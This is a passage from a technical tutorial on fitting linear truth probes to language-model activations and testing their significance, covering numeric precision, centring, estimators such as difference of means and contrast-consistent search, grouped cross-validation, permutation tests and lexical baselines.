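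Some studies leave out the chat format even for instruction-tuned models. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) uses a plain-text prompt that asks whether a statement is true or false and ends in "Answer:", where it reads the activations. This keeps the conditions the same during measurement and intervention, and lets base and tuned versions receive identical text. However, the tuned model is then working outside the format it was trained to use. Either format is defensible, but a probe should be fitted and tested in the same format.

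The input must also include the start token. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, found that its presence strongly affects the largest activations in Gemma models, though how much varies with model generation and size. A common mistake is to add the token twice, once with the chat format and once with the tokenizer.

### Number formats

Gemma 3's activations can be too large for float16, a common 16-bit number format with a maximum value of 65,504. The bfloat16 format also uses 16 bits and has a range of about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, but its steps are eight times as coarse, according to *Online Pseudo-average Shifting Attention(PASA) for Robust Low-precision LLM Inference* (2025). The float32 format uses 32 bits and has the same range as bfloat16, with far finer steps.

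Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, ran 5,000 texts through the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B and recorded a peak activation of 245,760, nearly four times the float16 limit. Exceeding that limit can cause a silent failure. When *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) ran three 12-billion-parameter models in float16, all 1,444 scores came back as "not a number" without an error message, and a program that didn't check for them would have counted them all as wrong answers.

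Lee ran the model in bfloat16 and saved the table in float16. This loses nothing for numbers of ordinary size, because float16 is more precise in that range, but any value above 65,504 becomes infinity. Lee's table presumably contained no infinite values, since the fitting software rejects them. It is safer to save the table and do all averaging in float32, and the table is small enough that doubling its size matters little.

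Saving activations in float32 does not recover precision already lost to bfloat16 rounding. Near 20,000, bfloat16 values are 128 apart, so a coordinate of that size cannot represent a change of 50. The five largest values that Chen and colleagues list for Gemma 3 4B are all multiples of 1,024, the step size in that range. A truth signal in such a coordinate would have to be very large to survive the rounding. Using the same format throughout also matters. When Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally fitted a probe on activations in one precision and used it on activations in another, its AUC fell by between 0.02 and 0.16.

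### Centring and standardising

Centring means subtracting the average activation from every activation, which matters because much of an activation is the same for every sentence. Owen and colleagues studied massive activations, which are values whose size is above 100 and at least a thousand times the median. They occur in a few fixed coordinates, mostly at the start token, at delimiters such as punctuation, and at words with little meaning. The full stop is therefore a likely place for them.

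In Gemma 3 4B, the massive activations seem to act as constants. Owen and colleagues measured perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text, on a standard set of Wikipedia articles. Setting the massive activations to zero raised perplexity from 6.88 to 172.25, but replacing them with their averages raised it only to 6.90. The model's predictions depend on these values, which barely vary with the input. Centring removes the constant part from the data before the fit, without changing the model.

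The average should come from the training sentences alone, as in the probes of Poulis and colleagues. Marks and Tegmark instead centred each dataset on its own average. Centring this way prevents a shift between topics from pushing every score over the threshold, but it assumes the new dataset has a known balance of true and false statements and cannot be done for a single new statement. AUC is the same either way, since it does not depend on a threshold.

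Standardising goes further and divides each centred coordinate by its standard deviation $s_j$ in the training data, so that all coordinates have the same spread:

$$z_j = \frac{h_j - \mu_j}{s_j}$$

Standardising is useful for any method that penalises large weights. Suppose one coordinate has a spread of 1,000 and another a spread of 1. To move the score by one unit, the first needs a weight of 0.001 and the second a weight of 1. A penalty on squared weights is then a million times larger for the second, regardless of how either coordinate relates to truth. Rathmayr and colleagues standardise for this reason. Dividing each fitted weight by $s_j$ turns the weights back into a direction in the original space. Skipping that step before comparing directions, or before adding one to the model's activations, gives wrong results without any warning.

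Each layer needs its own average and standard deviations. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) reports that in a 46-layer Gemma model, the average length of an activation grew from about 940 at the first layer to 42,900 at the last. Without rescaling, the same penalty would restrict the probe heavily in the early layers and hardly at all in the late ones.

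### The difference of means and its correction

With $\mu^+$ for the average activation of the true statements and $\mu^-$ for that of the false ones, the difference of means is

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

and the score of a centred activation is $\theta \cdot h$. There is nothing to tune. The method assumes that everything other than truth is balanced between the two groups, because whatever is not balanced ends up in $\theta$. For complete minimal pairs, $\theta$ equals the average of the within-pair differences.

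The difference of means takes no account of how noisy each coordinate is. Marks and Tegmark use the name mass-mean probing for a method that scores with $\theta$ on new kinds of data but applies a correction when the test data resemble the training data. The correction uses the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, computed after subtracting from each activation the average of its own class. The diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries record how pairs of coordinates vary together. The corrected direction is

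$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\theta$$

This is a classical method, linear discriminant analysis, which the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1936.

Take two coordinates with a mean difference of (2, 1), variances of 1 and 4, and no correlation. Then

$$\Sigma^{-1}\theta = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & \tfrac14 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

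The correction divides each coordinate's weight by that coordinate's variance. The second coordinate carries some information about truth, but its standard deviation of 2 is twice its mean difference, so its weight falls from a half to an eighth of the first coordinate's weight.

Comparing the gap between the two classes' average scores with the spread of scores within a class shows what this gains. The AUC in the last column assumes that the activations in each class follow a normal distribution.

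| Weights | Gap between averages | Standard deviation | Gap ÷ deviation | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), uncorrected | 5 | 2.83 | 1.77 | 0.894 |
| (1, 0), first coordinate only | 2 | 1 | 2.00 | 0.921 |
| (2, 0.25), corrected | 4.25 | 2.06 | 2.06 | 0.928 |

The uncorrected direction does worse than ignoring the noisy coordinate altogether, while the corrected one gets a little extra from it.

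Marks and Tegmark show that the correction is equivalent to whitening the space and then using the plain difference of means there. Whitening stretches and rotates the space until all directions have the same variance within a class.

$\Sigma$ is hard to estimate because it has about 3.3 million distinct entries for Gemma 3 4B. With 80 sentences in two classes, the sample covariance has nonzero variance along at most 78 directions, so it has no inverse. The usual fix is to add a small constant to the diagonal (often called shrinkage), but then the result depends on the constant. Correcting for $\Sigma$ also assumes that the noise has the same pattern in the test data, which is why Marks and Tegmark used the plain $\theta$ when they tested a probe on a different dataset.

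### Logistic regression

Logistic regression turns the score into a probability, $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$ with $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, and chooses the weights that give the correct labels high probability. With labels $y_i$ of +1 for true and −1 for false, the L2-regularised version minimises

$$\tfrac12 \lVert w \rVert^2 + C \sum_i \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i (w \cdot h_i + b)}\right)$$

The first term penalises large weights, and a small $C$ makes that penalty strong relative to the data. Lee used $C = 0.1$ on standardised activations, and added class weights because only 17 of the 85 prompts were coherent. Over the whole set, such class weights make an error on a coherent prompt count four times as much as an error on any other prompt.

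The penalty is essential when coordinates outnumber sentences. Some $w$ then separates the training data perfectly, and without the penalty, larger weights always improve the fit, so they grow without limit. Large datasets can need the penalty too. Rathmayr and colleagues had 15,090 labelled answers and activations of 2,048 to 5,120 coordinates. At the software's default of $C = 1$, one of their probes reached an AUC of 0.9995 on the training data but only 0.801 on the test data. Choosing $C$ by cross-validation on the training data gave the four probes test AUCs between 0.886 and 0.900. Reducing the activations to 512 dimensions before fitting helped almost as much.

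$C$ also changes the direction itself. When $C$ is very small and the classes are balanced, the weights are approximately

$$w \approx \frac{Cn}{4}\,(\mu^+ - \mu^-)$$

for $n$ statements, which is the difference of means up to scale. As $C$ grows, the fit turns towards the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. Two studies that both report "the logistic regression direction" may therefore mean rather different vectors.

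### When the fit tilts away from truth

Marks and Tegmark describe a case in which logistic regression classifies perfectly but returns the wrong direction. In this case, the activations represent truth along one direction and another feature along a second direction that is not orthogonal to the first, even though the two features vary independently in the data.

In an example with invented numbers, truth contributes (2, 0) to the activation of a true statement and (−2, 0) to that of a false one. The other feature, perhaps a geographical topic, contributes (1, 1) when present and (−1, −1) when absent.

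| | Geography | Not geography |
|---|---|---|
| True | (3, 1) | (1, −1) |
| False | (−1, 1) | (−3, −1) |

The difference of means is (4, 0), which is exactly the truth direction. The direction (1, −1), 45 degrees away, gives the widest-margin boundary. Along it, both true statements score 2 and both false ones score −2, because the negative second weight cancels the effect of geography. Logistic regression with a weak penalty converges on this direction. It is a better classifier, since a little noise would cause fewer errors. But (1, −1) equals (2, 0) minus (1, 1), so adding it to an activation makes the statement both "more true" and "less about geography".

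The covariance correction tilts the direction in the same way. Marks and Tegmark prove that if both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance, logistic regression with unlimited data finds the direction $\Sigma^{-1}\theta$. They see an advantage in mass-mean probing because it uses $\theta$ as the candidate for the feature and $\Sigma^{-1}\theta$ only to draw the boundary. This account fits their finding that the difference-of-means direction from the city sentences changed a model's answers far more than the logistic regression direction did, but the finding does not prove that overlapping features were the reason.

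The advantage disappears if the dataset is unbalanced. Suppose three quarters of the true statements are about geography, but only a quarter of the false ones are. The difference of means becomes (5, 1), which leans towards geography, while the widest-margin direction is still (1, −1). Although the difference of means can handle a feature that overlaps with truth in the model, it can't handle one that correlates with truth in the data, so it relies more on well-matched statements than the widest-margin direction does.

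### The leading direction of paired differences

Minimal pairs allow a fit that hardly uses labels. Vicidomini takes the difference $d_i = h_{\text{true}} - h_{\text{false}}$ for each pair, stacks these differences as the rows of a matrix $D$, and computes its singular value decomposition $D = USV^\top$. The first column of $V$ is the leading singular vector $v_1$. It is the unit vector along which the differences are largest in total squared size:

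$$v_1 = \arg\max_{\lVert v \rVert = 1} \sum_i (d_i \cdot v)^2 = \arg\max_{\lVert v \rVert = 1} v^\top D^\top D\, v$$

The line through $v_1$ does not depend on which sentence of a pair is called true. To prove this, write

$$D^\top D = \sum_i d_i d_i^\top$$

Swapping the two sentences of a pair replaces $d_i$ with $-d_i$. Since $(-d_i)(-d_i)^\top = d_i d_i^\top$, the sum stays the same, and so does every direction that maximises it. The fitted line therefore doesn't depend on which sentence in each pair is labelled true. The vectors $v_1$ and $-v_1$ fit equally well, but a single label is enough to decide which one points towards "true". Vicidomini acknowledges that the method as a whole is not unsupervised, since writing a minimal pair requires knowing the fact.

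The method assumes that truth causes the largest differences within the pairs, and trading endings can break that assumption. Suppose truth adds (1, 0) to each difference, and having "France" instead of "Japan" adds (0, 3). The Paris pair then differs by (1, 3). The true ending of the Tokyo pair is "Japan", so that pair differs by (1, −3). The word's opposite effects cancel in the average, which is (1, 0), the effect of truth alone. But squaring removes the signs, so the squares add up to 2 in the first coordinate and 18 in the second, and the leading singular vector is (0, 1), the effect of the word alone. Reading the activations at the full stop reduces the word's effect, and using many different endings spreads it over many directions, but with only a few couples that trade endings, the difference of means is safer. Pairs that mix affirmative and negated sentences have the same problem,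 because the leading direction then follows polarity.

### Contrast-consistent search

The search that Burns and colleagues devised starts from two texts for each yes-no question $q_i$: $x_i^+$, answered "Yes", and $x_i^-$, answered "No". The activations of the "Yes" texts are centred on their own average and those of the "No" texts on theirs, because otherwise the easiest difference to find would be the answer word. A linear score passed through $\sigma$ gives each text a probability of being true, $p_i^+$ and $p_i^-$. The search then minimises the average over all questions of

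$$\left[p_i^+ - (1 - p_i^-)\right]^2 + \min(p_i^+, p_i^-)^2$$

The first term penalizes the two probabilities for not adding up to one, and the second favors having one of them near zero. Both terms are needed because the probe could satisfy the first alone by assigning 0.5 to every text, or the second alone by setting both probabilities to zero.

| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | First term | Second term | Total |
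|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

To answer a question, the probe averages $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$, which gives 0.85 in the first row. The search can get stuck in a poor solution, so Burns and colleagues ran it ten times and kept the run with the lowest total.

Swapping "true" and "false" throughout leaves the total unchanged, so the direction's sign is again undetermined. In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy. With test sets of about 400 questions, this raises the average accuracy of random guessing only from 50% to 52%. With four questions, it would raise it to 69%, so a small study should choose the sign using training data.

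Separate centring also causes a problem if every $x^+$ is the true sentence and every $x^-$ the false one, as can happen with ready-made true-false pairs. Subtracting the two averages then removes the difference of means, which is most of what the search is supposed to find. About half of the $x^+$ texts therefore have to be true. Marks and Tegmark met this condition by pairing city sentences with their negations.

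The method assumes that truth is the clearest feature that flips between the two texts, but the formula has no term for truth, and any other feature that flips in a balanced way can satisfy it equally well. Burns and colleagues also tried a simpler version, close to Vicidomini's method, which takes the leading principal component of the centred differences. Its average accuracy was 70.1%, only about one point below that of the full search, so the pairing and centring seem to account for most of the method's accuracy.

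### Activations of very different lengths

The length of an activation is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. If a few activations are much longer than the others, they can dominate an average. Suppose ten true statements all have the activation (10, 1) and ten false ones have (10, −1), so the difference of means is (0, 2). If one true activation becomes twenty times as long, (200, 20), without changing direction, the average of the true statements becomes (29, 2.9). The difference of means is then (19, 3.9), which points 78 degrees away from the original and mostly reflects the length of that one activation.

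Methods based on squares are even more sensitive to differences in activation length. Principal component analysis, which researchers use to plot activations in two dimensions, picks the directions in which the data vary most. If lengths vary a lot, the first axis mostly shows length, as happened at layer 12 in Lee's study of Gemma 3 4B. A lack of visible clusters is then weak evidence against a truth direction.

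Several checks take only minutes:

- **Correlate the scores with length.** A strong correlation, either for the probe's scores or for the first axis of a plot, is a warning. It is also worth testing how well length alone separates true from false.
- **Rescale every activation to length one and refit.** A direction that depends on truth should survive this with a similar held-out AUC.
- **For paired differences, rescale each difference instead.** When Vicidomini did so in four models, the new axis was nearly parallel to the old one (cosines of 0.966 to 0.984) and the AUC rose by at most 0.016, so long differences had not driven the result.
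- **Look at single coordinates.** Rescaling to length one does not help if one coordinate makes up nearly the whole length. In the token where Chen and colleagues found Gemma 3 4B's peak of 245,760, the median coordinate was 86.5. If all the others were near that median, the largest would account for over 99.9% of the squared length. Standardising each coordinate handles this better.

Rescaling an activation to length one discards its original length, but Gemma 3 also discards much of that information because each layer rescales the residual stream before using it.

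### Choosing an estimator

| Data or purpose | Where to start | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A few dozen balanced pairs | Difference of means | Any imbalance in wording goes straight into the direction |
| Hundreds of labelled statements or more, tested on the same kind | Logistic regression, with $C$ chosen on training data | The direction tilts to cancel other features |
| The same, with far more statements than coordinates | Covariance-corrected difference of means | The noise may have a different pattern in new data |
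| Pairs in which one sentence is true but nobody has recorded which | Leading singular vector | Something other than truth may vary more |
| Yes-no questions without answers | Contrast-consistent search | Another feature may flip just as consistently |
| A direction to add to the model's activations | Difference of means | It may include features that go along with truth |

The difference of means is the natural first fit for the ten families of the worked set. A strongly penalised logistic regression is also worth running, because the simpler method may fall short in small models. Marks and Tegmark found the difference of means less accurate than both logistic regression and contrast-consistent search in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, but about as accurate in the larger models. Logistic regression also lost far less accuracy on mixed material than Vicidomini's single axis did. If the two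 fits score about the same on held-out families but point in clearly different directions, the data do not determine a single truth direction, and adding more varied statements will help more than trying another estimator.

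## Testing whether the score means anything

Every estimator described so far returns a direction and a score, even when the labels are random. A score is evidence only if it is higher than the same procedure would get from activations that contain no information about truth. With 2,560 coordinates, a few dozen sentences and 35 layers to choose from, that baseline can be surprisingly high.

### Why a perfect fit shows nothing

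A linear probe on Gemma 3 4B has 2,561 adjustable numbers, the 2,560 weights and the threshold. Take $N$ sentences, give each a label $y_i$ of +1 or −1 in any way at all, and require the probe's score to equal the label:

$$w \cdot h_i + b = y_i, \qquad i = 1, \dots, N$$

These are $N$ linear equations in 2,561 unknowns. If $N$ is at most 2,561 and the activations are in general position, meaning that they have no special alignment such as three points on one line, the equations have a solution for every choice of labels, so a probe can separate the sentences under any labelling. Perfect training accuracy on a hundred prompts is therefore not evidence that the probe has found a truth direction, because a probe could reach it under any of the $2^{100}$ possible labellings.

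The information theorist Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 what happens with more points. In $D$ dimensions, the number of labellings that a linear probe with a threshold can separate is

$$2\sum_{k=0}^{D} \binom{N-1}{k}$$

In a plane, a straight line can separate all 8 labellings of three points and 14 of the 16 labellings of four. For the corners of a square, the two exceptions put diagonally opposite corners in the same class and adjacent corners in different classes. The share of separable labellings falls to one half at $N = 2(D+1)$, which for Gemma 3 4B is 5,122 sentences. Few truth datasets for small models are that large.

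Regularisation helps because fitting random labels usually takes larger weights than fitting a real pattern. Sentences with similar activations will often have opposite random labels, and only large weights can separate them. If many sentences share a truth direction, much smaller weights are enough. But the penalty has to suit the data. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) chose it on separate validation sentences for each combination of model, layer and dataset, which raised average test accuracy by 3.5 percentage points over a fixed penalty. Choosing the penalty this way also made the direction more stable. When they repeatedly dropped a fifth of the sentences and refitted, the typical cosine between the directions was 0.90, compared with 0.81 for the fixed penalty.

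A penalised probe can still memorise its training labels, so only its score on held-out sentences counts. Memorised labels don't help on a held-out sentence unless it resembles a training sentence.

### Split by family, not by sentence

If a researcher writes several versions of each statement and splits them at random, "Paris is in France" can end up in the training set and "Paris lies in France" in the test set. Their activations are probably close together, so a probe that has memorised the label of one will classify the other correctly. It would do this equally well if each statement's label were chosen at random and shared by all its paraphrases.

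Grouped cross-validation prevents the probe from being tested on statement families it was trained on. The researcher divides the families, rather than the sentences, into folds (often five), fits the probe on all but one fold, scores it on the remaining one, and repeats until each fold has been the test set once. With five folds, each test fold of the worked set holds two of the ten families, or 16 sentences. The researcher must also calculate the averages for centring and the standard deviations, and choose the penalty strength, using only the training folds.

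In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) corrected two of his earlier results, which were wrong because related examples had appeared in both the training and test sets. One probe predicted which of two chatbot replies a person had preferred. Each pair of replies supplied two rows of data: the difference between their activations and the negative of that difference. A random split by row often put one of these in the training set and the other in the test set, and the probe scored 84.5%. When the data was split by pair, it scored 61.5%. The other probe labelled replies one at a time. About three quarters of its test replies had their partner in the training set, with the same conversation and the opposite label. The probe tended to give a test reply its partner's label, so it scored 21.75%, far below chance. Its corrected score was 54.9%.

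The size of the leak is hard to predict. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tested a detector of a Llama model's errors on questions about scientists. The detector's AUC was 0.904 with a random split and 0.765 when all questions about one person stayed on the same side of the split, though a second change in the procedure may explain part of the gap. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) probed a small model's word categories and kept variants of the same word together. Median balanced accuracy fell only from 0.874 to 0.841, but for one category it fell to exactly 0.5, which is chance, so everything above chance in that category's score had come from the leak. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), grouping changed the AUC by no more than 0.003 in any of five models. The number of groups with members on both sides of the split must be zero, and Kirin advises counting them, which takes one line of code.

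### The best of 35 layers

Most studies fit a probe at every layer and report the best one. Even without any signal, the best of 35 noisy scores will usually be above 0.5. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) retrained its probes on shuffled labels for four models and four styles of writing. The AUC averaged 0.488 over all layers, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, but the best layer's AUC ranged from 0.497 to 0.622. That range is the right baseline for a published best-layer score.

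One solution is to choose the layer using only the training folds. For each test fold, the researcher runs a smaller cross-validation on the other four and picks the layer that does best. They then refit the probe at that layer on all four folds before scoring the test fold. Different test folds may end up with different layers, so the average score measures the whole procedure, including the search. If the researcher wants to name a single layer, they can fix it in advance or choose it on other data.

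The alternative is to report the best layer and take the search into account when calculating how surprising its score is.

### The permutation test

It is tempting to compare a cross-validated accuracy with coin tossing, using the binomial distribution. *The Decoding Toolbox (TDT)*, a guide to similar classifiers for brain scans, warns against this because cross-validated accuracies do not follow that distribution. The probes from different folds share most of their training data, so their errors are related. A permutation test avoids the problem by measuring what chance looks like on the same activations:

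1. Run the full procedure with the real labels and record the score.
2. Shuffle the labels and run the full procedure again, including the fitting.
3. Repeat the shuffling $m$ times and count the shuffles, $b$, that score at least as well as the real labels.
4. Calculate

$$P = \frac{1 + b}{m + 1}$$

If the labels carry no information, the real labelling is one more random draw, and its score is equally likely to have any rank among the $m+1$ scores. The chance that at most $b$ shuffles match or beat it is $(b+1)/(m+1)$, which is where the formula comes from. Leaving out the ones, which gives $b/m$, is a common error. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) gives the example of 30,000 genes with no effect, each tested with 1,000 shuffles. About 30 would get a $P$ of exactly zero and count as significant after any correction for multiple testing.

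The shuffling has to take the families into account. Shuffling the 80 labels one by one treats the sentences as independent, although they come from only ten families. Shuffled scores then tend to stay too close to 0.5, which makes the real score look more surprising than it is. Vicidomini, whose families are single pairs, swaps "true" and "false" at random within each pair. For the worked set, a natural choice is to toss a coin for each family and, on heads, reverse all eight of its labels. In the Paris and Tokyo family, the reversed labels would be correct if Paris were in Japan and Tokyo in France.

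Ten families allow $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ such labellings. Reversing every label also reverses the fitted direction, which leaves the AUC unchanged, so there are only 512 different results. A computer can run them all, but $P$ cannot be smaller than 1/512, or about 0.002, however well the probe works.

Every choice that depends on the labels should be repeated in each shuffle. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026), for example, repeated its search for the best penalty within each of 1,000 shuffles. Keeping part of the procedure fixed can make $P$ too small. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) used probes to test whether a model had seen a benchmark during training, and subtracted an estimated baseline from the probe's score. One result had $P = 0.0075$ with the baseline held fixed, but $P = 0.0745$ once he allowed for uncertainty in the baseline.

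### Two ways to correct for the layers

The Bonferroni correction multiplies the $P$ value at the best layer by the number of layers tested, up to a maximum of 1. For Gemma 3 4B, Lee multiplied by 35. The correction is valid however the layers are related, but it is strict when their scores rise and fall together, as they tend to in a residual stream because each layer adds to the last. With 35 layers, a corrected value of 0.05 requires at least 699 shuffles. With only 200, the smallest possible corrected value is 35/201, or about 0.17, so no result could be significant.

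The other method repeats the whole layer search for each shuffle, fitting all 35 layers and keeping only the best score. The researcher then compares the real best score with these shuffled best scores, using the same formula. Brain-imaging researchers have long corrected for thousands of locations this way, as *Permutation inference for the general linear model* describes. If neighbouring layers give nearly the same score, searching through them adds little to the shuffled maximum, so the correction is small. Vicidomini used this method on 45 pairs. The best layer's AUC averaged 0.588 across shuffles, and one shuffle in twenty reached 0.664, so a real best AUC of 0.65 would have been unremarkable. None of the 200 shuffles matched the real score of 0.938, which gives $P = 1/201$.

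Repeating the search with shuffled labels is the better default, since the probes are small and it takes only computing time. If the researcher also tried three token positions, the search covers 105 combinations, and both corrections have to include them all.

### A significant score along an arbitrary direction

A small $P$ value shows that the scores are related to the labels, but not that the direction is special. Yen (2026) found this in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*. Yen gave Qwen2.5-7B biographies with one year altered and collected 108 claims in which the model restored the true year and 62 in which it copied the false one. A probe fitted on different data, about conflicts between a text and the model's memory, separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.98 at the last layer. A permutation test over 21 layers gave the smallest possible $P$ value, 0.0005.

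Yen then scored the same claims along 1,000 random directions. At that layer, the middle 95% of them had AUCs between 0.09 and 0.91. Probes fitted directly on the claims reached at least 0.98 at every layer, so the two groups evidently differed along many directions. Yen also compared the original probe with random directions drawn in three ways, correcting for the 21 layers. The result was significant only at the last layer, and only for two of the three ways of drawing directions. Anyone who applies an existing truth direction to a small new dataset should make this comparison, which needs no further runs of the language model.

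### Baselines without the model

A probe's score should also be compared with what simpler information can achieve. The most basic baseline is token count. If a classifier given only each sentence's length does as well as the probe, the activations have added nothing. Kirin's seemingly modest 61.5% was well above the 51.8% scored by choosing the longer reply and the 52.9% scored by a classifier using both the lengths of the replies and the sizes of their activations.

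A stronger baseline is a wording classifier like Garg's, fitted to words and short runs of letters. It usually counts them with TF-IDF, which gives less weight to those found in many sentences. The classifier should use the same folds as the probe.

If a lexical baseline scores near chance, no words or spellings that recur across families mark the true sentences strongly enough for a linear classifier to learn them from the training set. This is useful to know, but holding out families may almost guarantee that result. When the Paris and Tokyo family is the test set, the training sentences in the worked set contain none of the words "Paris", "France", "Tokyo" or "Japan". A word classifier can use only words like "is", "in" and "not", which are equally common in true and false sentences, so its AUC is exactly 0.5. The probe has an advantage unrelated to truth, because the model represents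 related words similarly and a shortcut learned from some place names can carry over to others. A fairer baseline is a classifier fitted to the average of the model's own token vectors over the sentence.

A frequency baseline can't rule out effects that depend on how words combine, including how familiar a combination is. A probe could also respond to grammar, or to the kind of question a sentence raises, even when no single word indicates either. The statements have to be designed to control for these possibilities.

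The embedding layer can't serve as a lexical baseline if every activation comes from the full stop. A probe on that layer then has an AUC of 0.5 whatever words the sentences contain, so a higher score in later layers could still reflect wording.

### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) wanted to know how much of a probe's accuracy came from its ability to memorise. They probed ELMo, an earlier language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. For the control task, they gave each word a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They called the difference between the probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task selectivity.

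| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, first ELMo layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, first layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, second ELMo layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The neural network gained 0.1 points on the real task and over 21 on the random one, which is a strong argument for linear probes. In the comparison of layers, the first layer has the higher accuracy, but Hewitt and Liang suggest that this may be because words are easier to identify there. Similarly, the layer with the best truth score might be the one where some shortcut is easiest to read.

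Later researchers have disputed what selectivity measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks do not resemble language, because they give a word like "love" only one label when it can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy fell substantially when the probes were applied to a model with random weights, so control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. Selectivity is therefore best used to compare probes on the same activations.

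The original control task doesn't transfer directly to truth probes. If each family gets its own random label and whole families are held out, the probe cannot learn the test labels, and the control scores about 50% however much the probe memorises. The control has to preserve something that recurs across the split. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used such a control for probes that predict whether a model will recover the right answer from a given state. Success rates differ between positions in the text, so a probe could score well just by recognising a state's position. The control shuffled labels only among states at the same position, which preserved the success rate at each position. The real probes' AUCs were still higher than the control probes' by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another. For truth statements,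 a researcher could shuffle labels among sentences with the same template, so that the control probe keeps any advantage from recognising the template.

### How many sentences there really are

Eighty sentences from ten families contain less information than 80 unrelated ones. If a probe is wrong about "Paris is in France", it is more likely to be wrong about "Paris is not in Japan" too. For an average such as accuracy, a standard approximation for the effective number of sentences is

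$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

where $k$ is the number of sentences per family and $\rho$ is the correlation between errors within a family. With 80 sentences, families of eight and $\rho = 0.5$, it is about 18.

A bootstrap over families makes the same allowance without needing $\rho$. The researcher repeatedly draws ten families at random, allowing repeats, recalculates the score each time, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), Kirin resampled questions instead of answers for this reason. Grouping does not always matter. In one of Yen's comparisons, the 67 positive examples came from 63 people, and resampling by person barely changed the interval. With only ten families, the bootstrap interval is rough. The bootstrap also usually keeps the fitted probe fixed, so the interval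 excludes variation from fitting on different sentences.

Splitting the same dataset again with new random seeds does not add new data. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) averages its probe accuracies over five splits of the same 300 sentence pairs, but gives an uncertainty of about 4.6 points, the standard error for a single test set of 120 pairs.

### When the AUC is well below 0.5

An AUC of 0.08 is as far from chance as one of 0.92, but the false statement scores higher in 92% of comparisons, which helps show what the direction tracks. Vicidomini fitted an axis on affirmative sentences and got an AUC of 0.981 on held-out affirmative sentences and 0.079 on negated ones. If the axis had merely failed to carry over to negated sentences, the second AUC would have been near 0.5. The much lower value shows that negation reversed whatever the axis was measuring.

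Other low scores have more ordinary causes. Leakage can produce them, as with Kirin's 21.75%. Yen saw an accuracy of 0.244 when the two opposite-labelled versions of an example fell on different sides of the split, and 0.56 when they stayed together. Small samples can also produce low scores. Suppose a classifier always predicts the more common label in its training set and is tested on ten true and ten false statements, leaving out one at a time. Leaving out a true statement makes "false" the more common label, and vice versa, so the classifier is wrong every time. An arbitrary direction may also score low on a small set by chance. Yen's transferred probe had AUCs of 0.22 and 0.18 at two layers, both within the range that random directions produced.

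A permutation test for reversals should count shuffles whose scores are at least as far from 0.5, in either direction, as the observed score. If the reversal survives that test and a grouped split, it is probably real. The researcher still can't reverse the probe's sign after looking at the test labels and report 0.08 as 0.92. The decision to reverse the sign has to be based on other data.

### From fold scores to a corrected P value

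The following numbers are invented. A researcher fits a difference-of-means probe to the worked set, using five folds of two families each, and finds the highest average AUC at layer 17. Each test fold has eight true and eight false sentences, so its AUC is based on 64 comparisons. The last two columns show the results when the researcher chooses the layer using the other four folds.

| Test fold | AUC at layer 17 | Layer chosen by the other folds | AUC at that layer |
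|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | 17 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 19 | 0.672 |
| 3 | 0.938 | 17 | 0.938 |
| 4 | 0.688 | 22 | 0.609 |
| 5 | 0.844 | 17 | 0.844 |
| Average | 0.819 | | 0.788 |

The researcher averages the five AUCs instead of pooling all 80 scores, because each fold has its own probe and scores from different probes may not be on the same scale. The better estimate of performance on new families is 0.788, because 0.819 is biased upward by the researcher's use of test-fold results to choose layer 17.

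To test the 0.819, the researcher runs all 511 other ways of reversing the families' labels. At layer 17 alone, two of them reach 0.819 or more, so

$$P = \frac{1 + 2}{511 + 1} \approx 0.006$$

Bonferroni correction multiplies the unrounded value by 35 and gives 0.21. In fact, no result from ten families could survive that correction, since even the smallest possible value, 1/512, becomes 0.07. When the researcher keeps the best of the 35 layers for each relabelling, 19 of the 511 reach 0.819:

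$$P = \frac{1 + 19}{511 + 1} \approx 0.039$$

This is modest evidence that something related to the labels carries over between families. Adding ten more families would strengthen this evidence far more than adding ten more paraphrases for each existing family.

### A checklist for reading a probing paper

- How many independent families are there, as opposed to sentences, and does any family appear on both sides of the split?
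- Did the test data influence the choice of layer, token position or penalty? If so, does the $P$ value account for the whole search?
- Did the shuffles keep families together, and were there enough of them to reach significance after correction?
- How well do length, word frequencies and averaged token vectors do on the same folds?
- If the direction came from another dataset, how do random directions score on this one?
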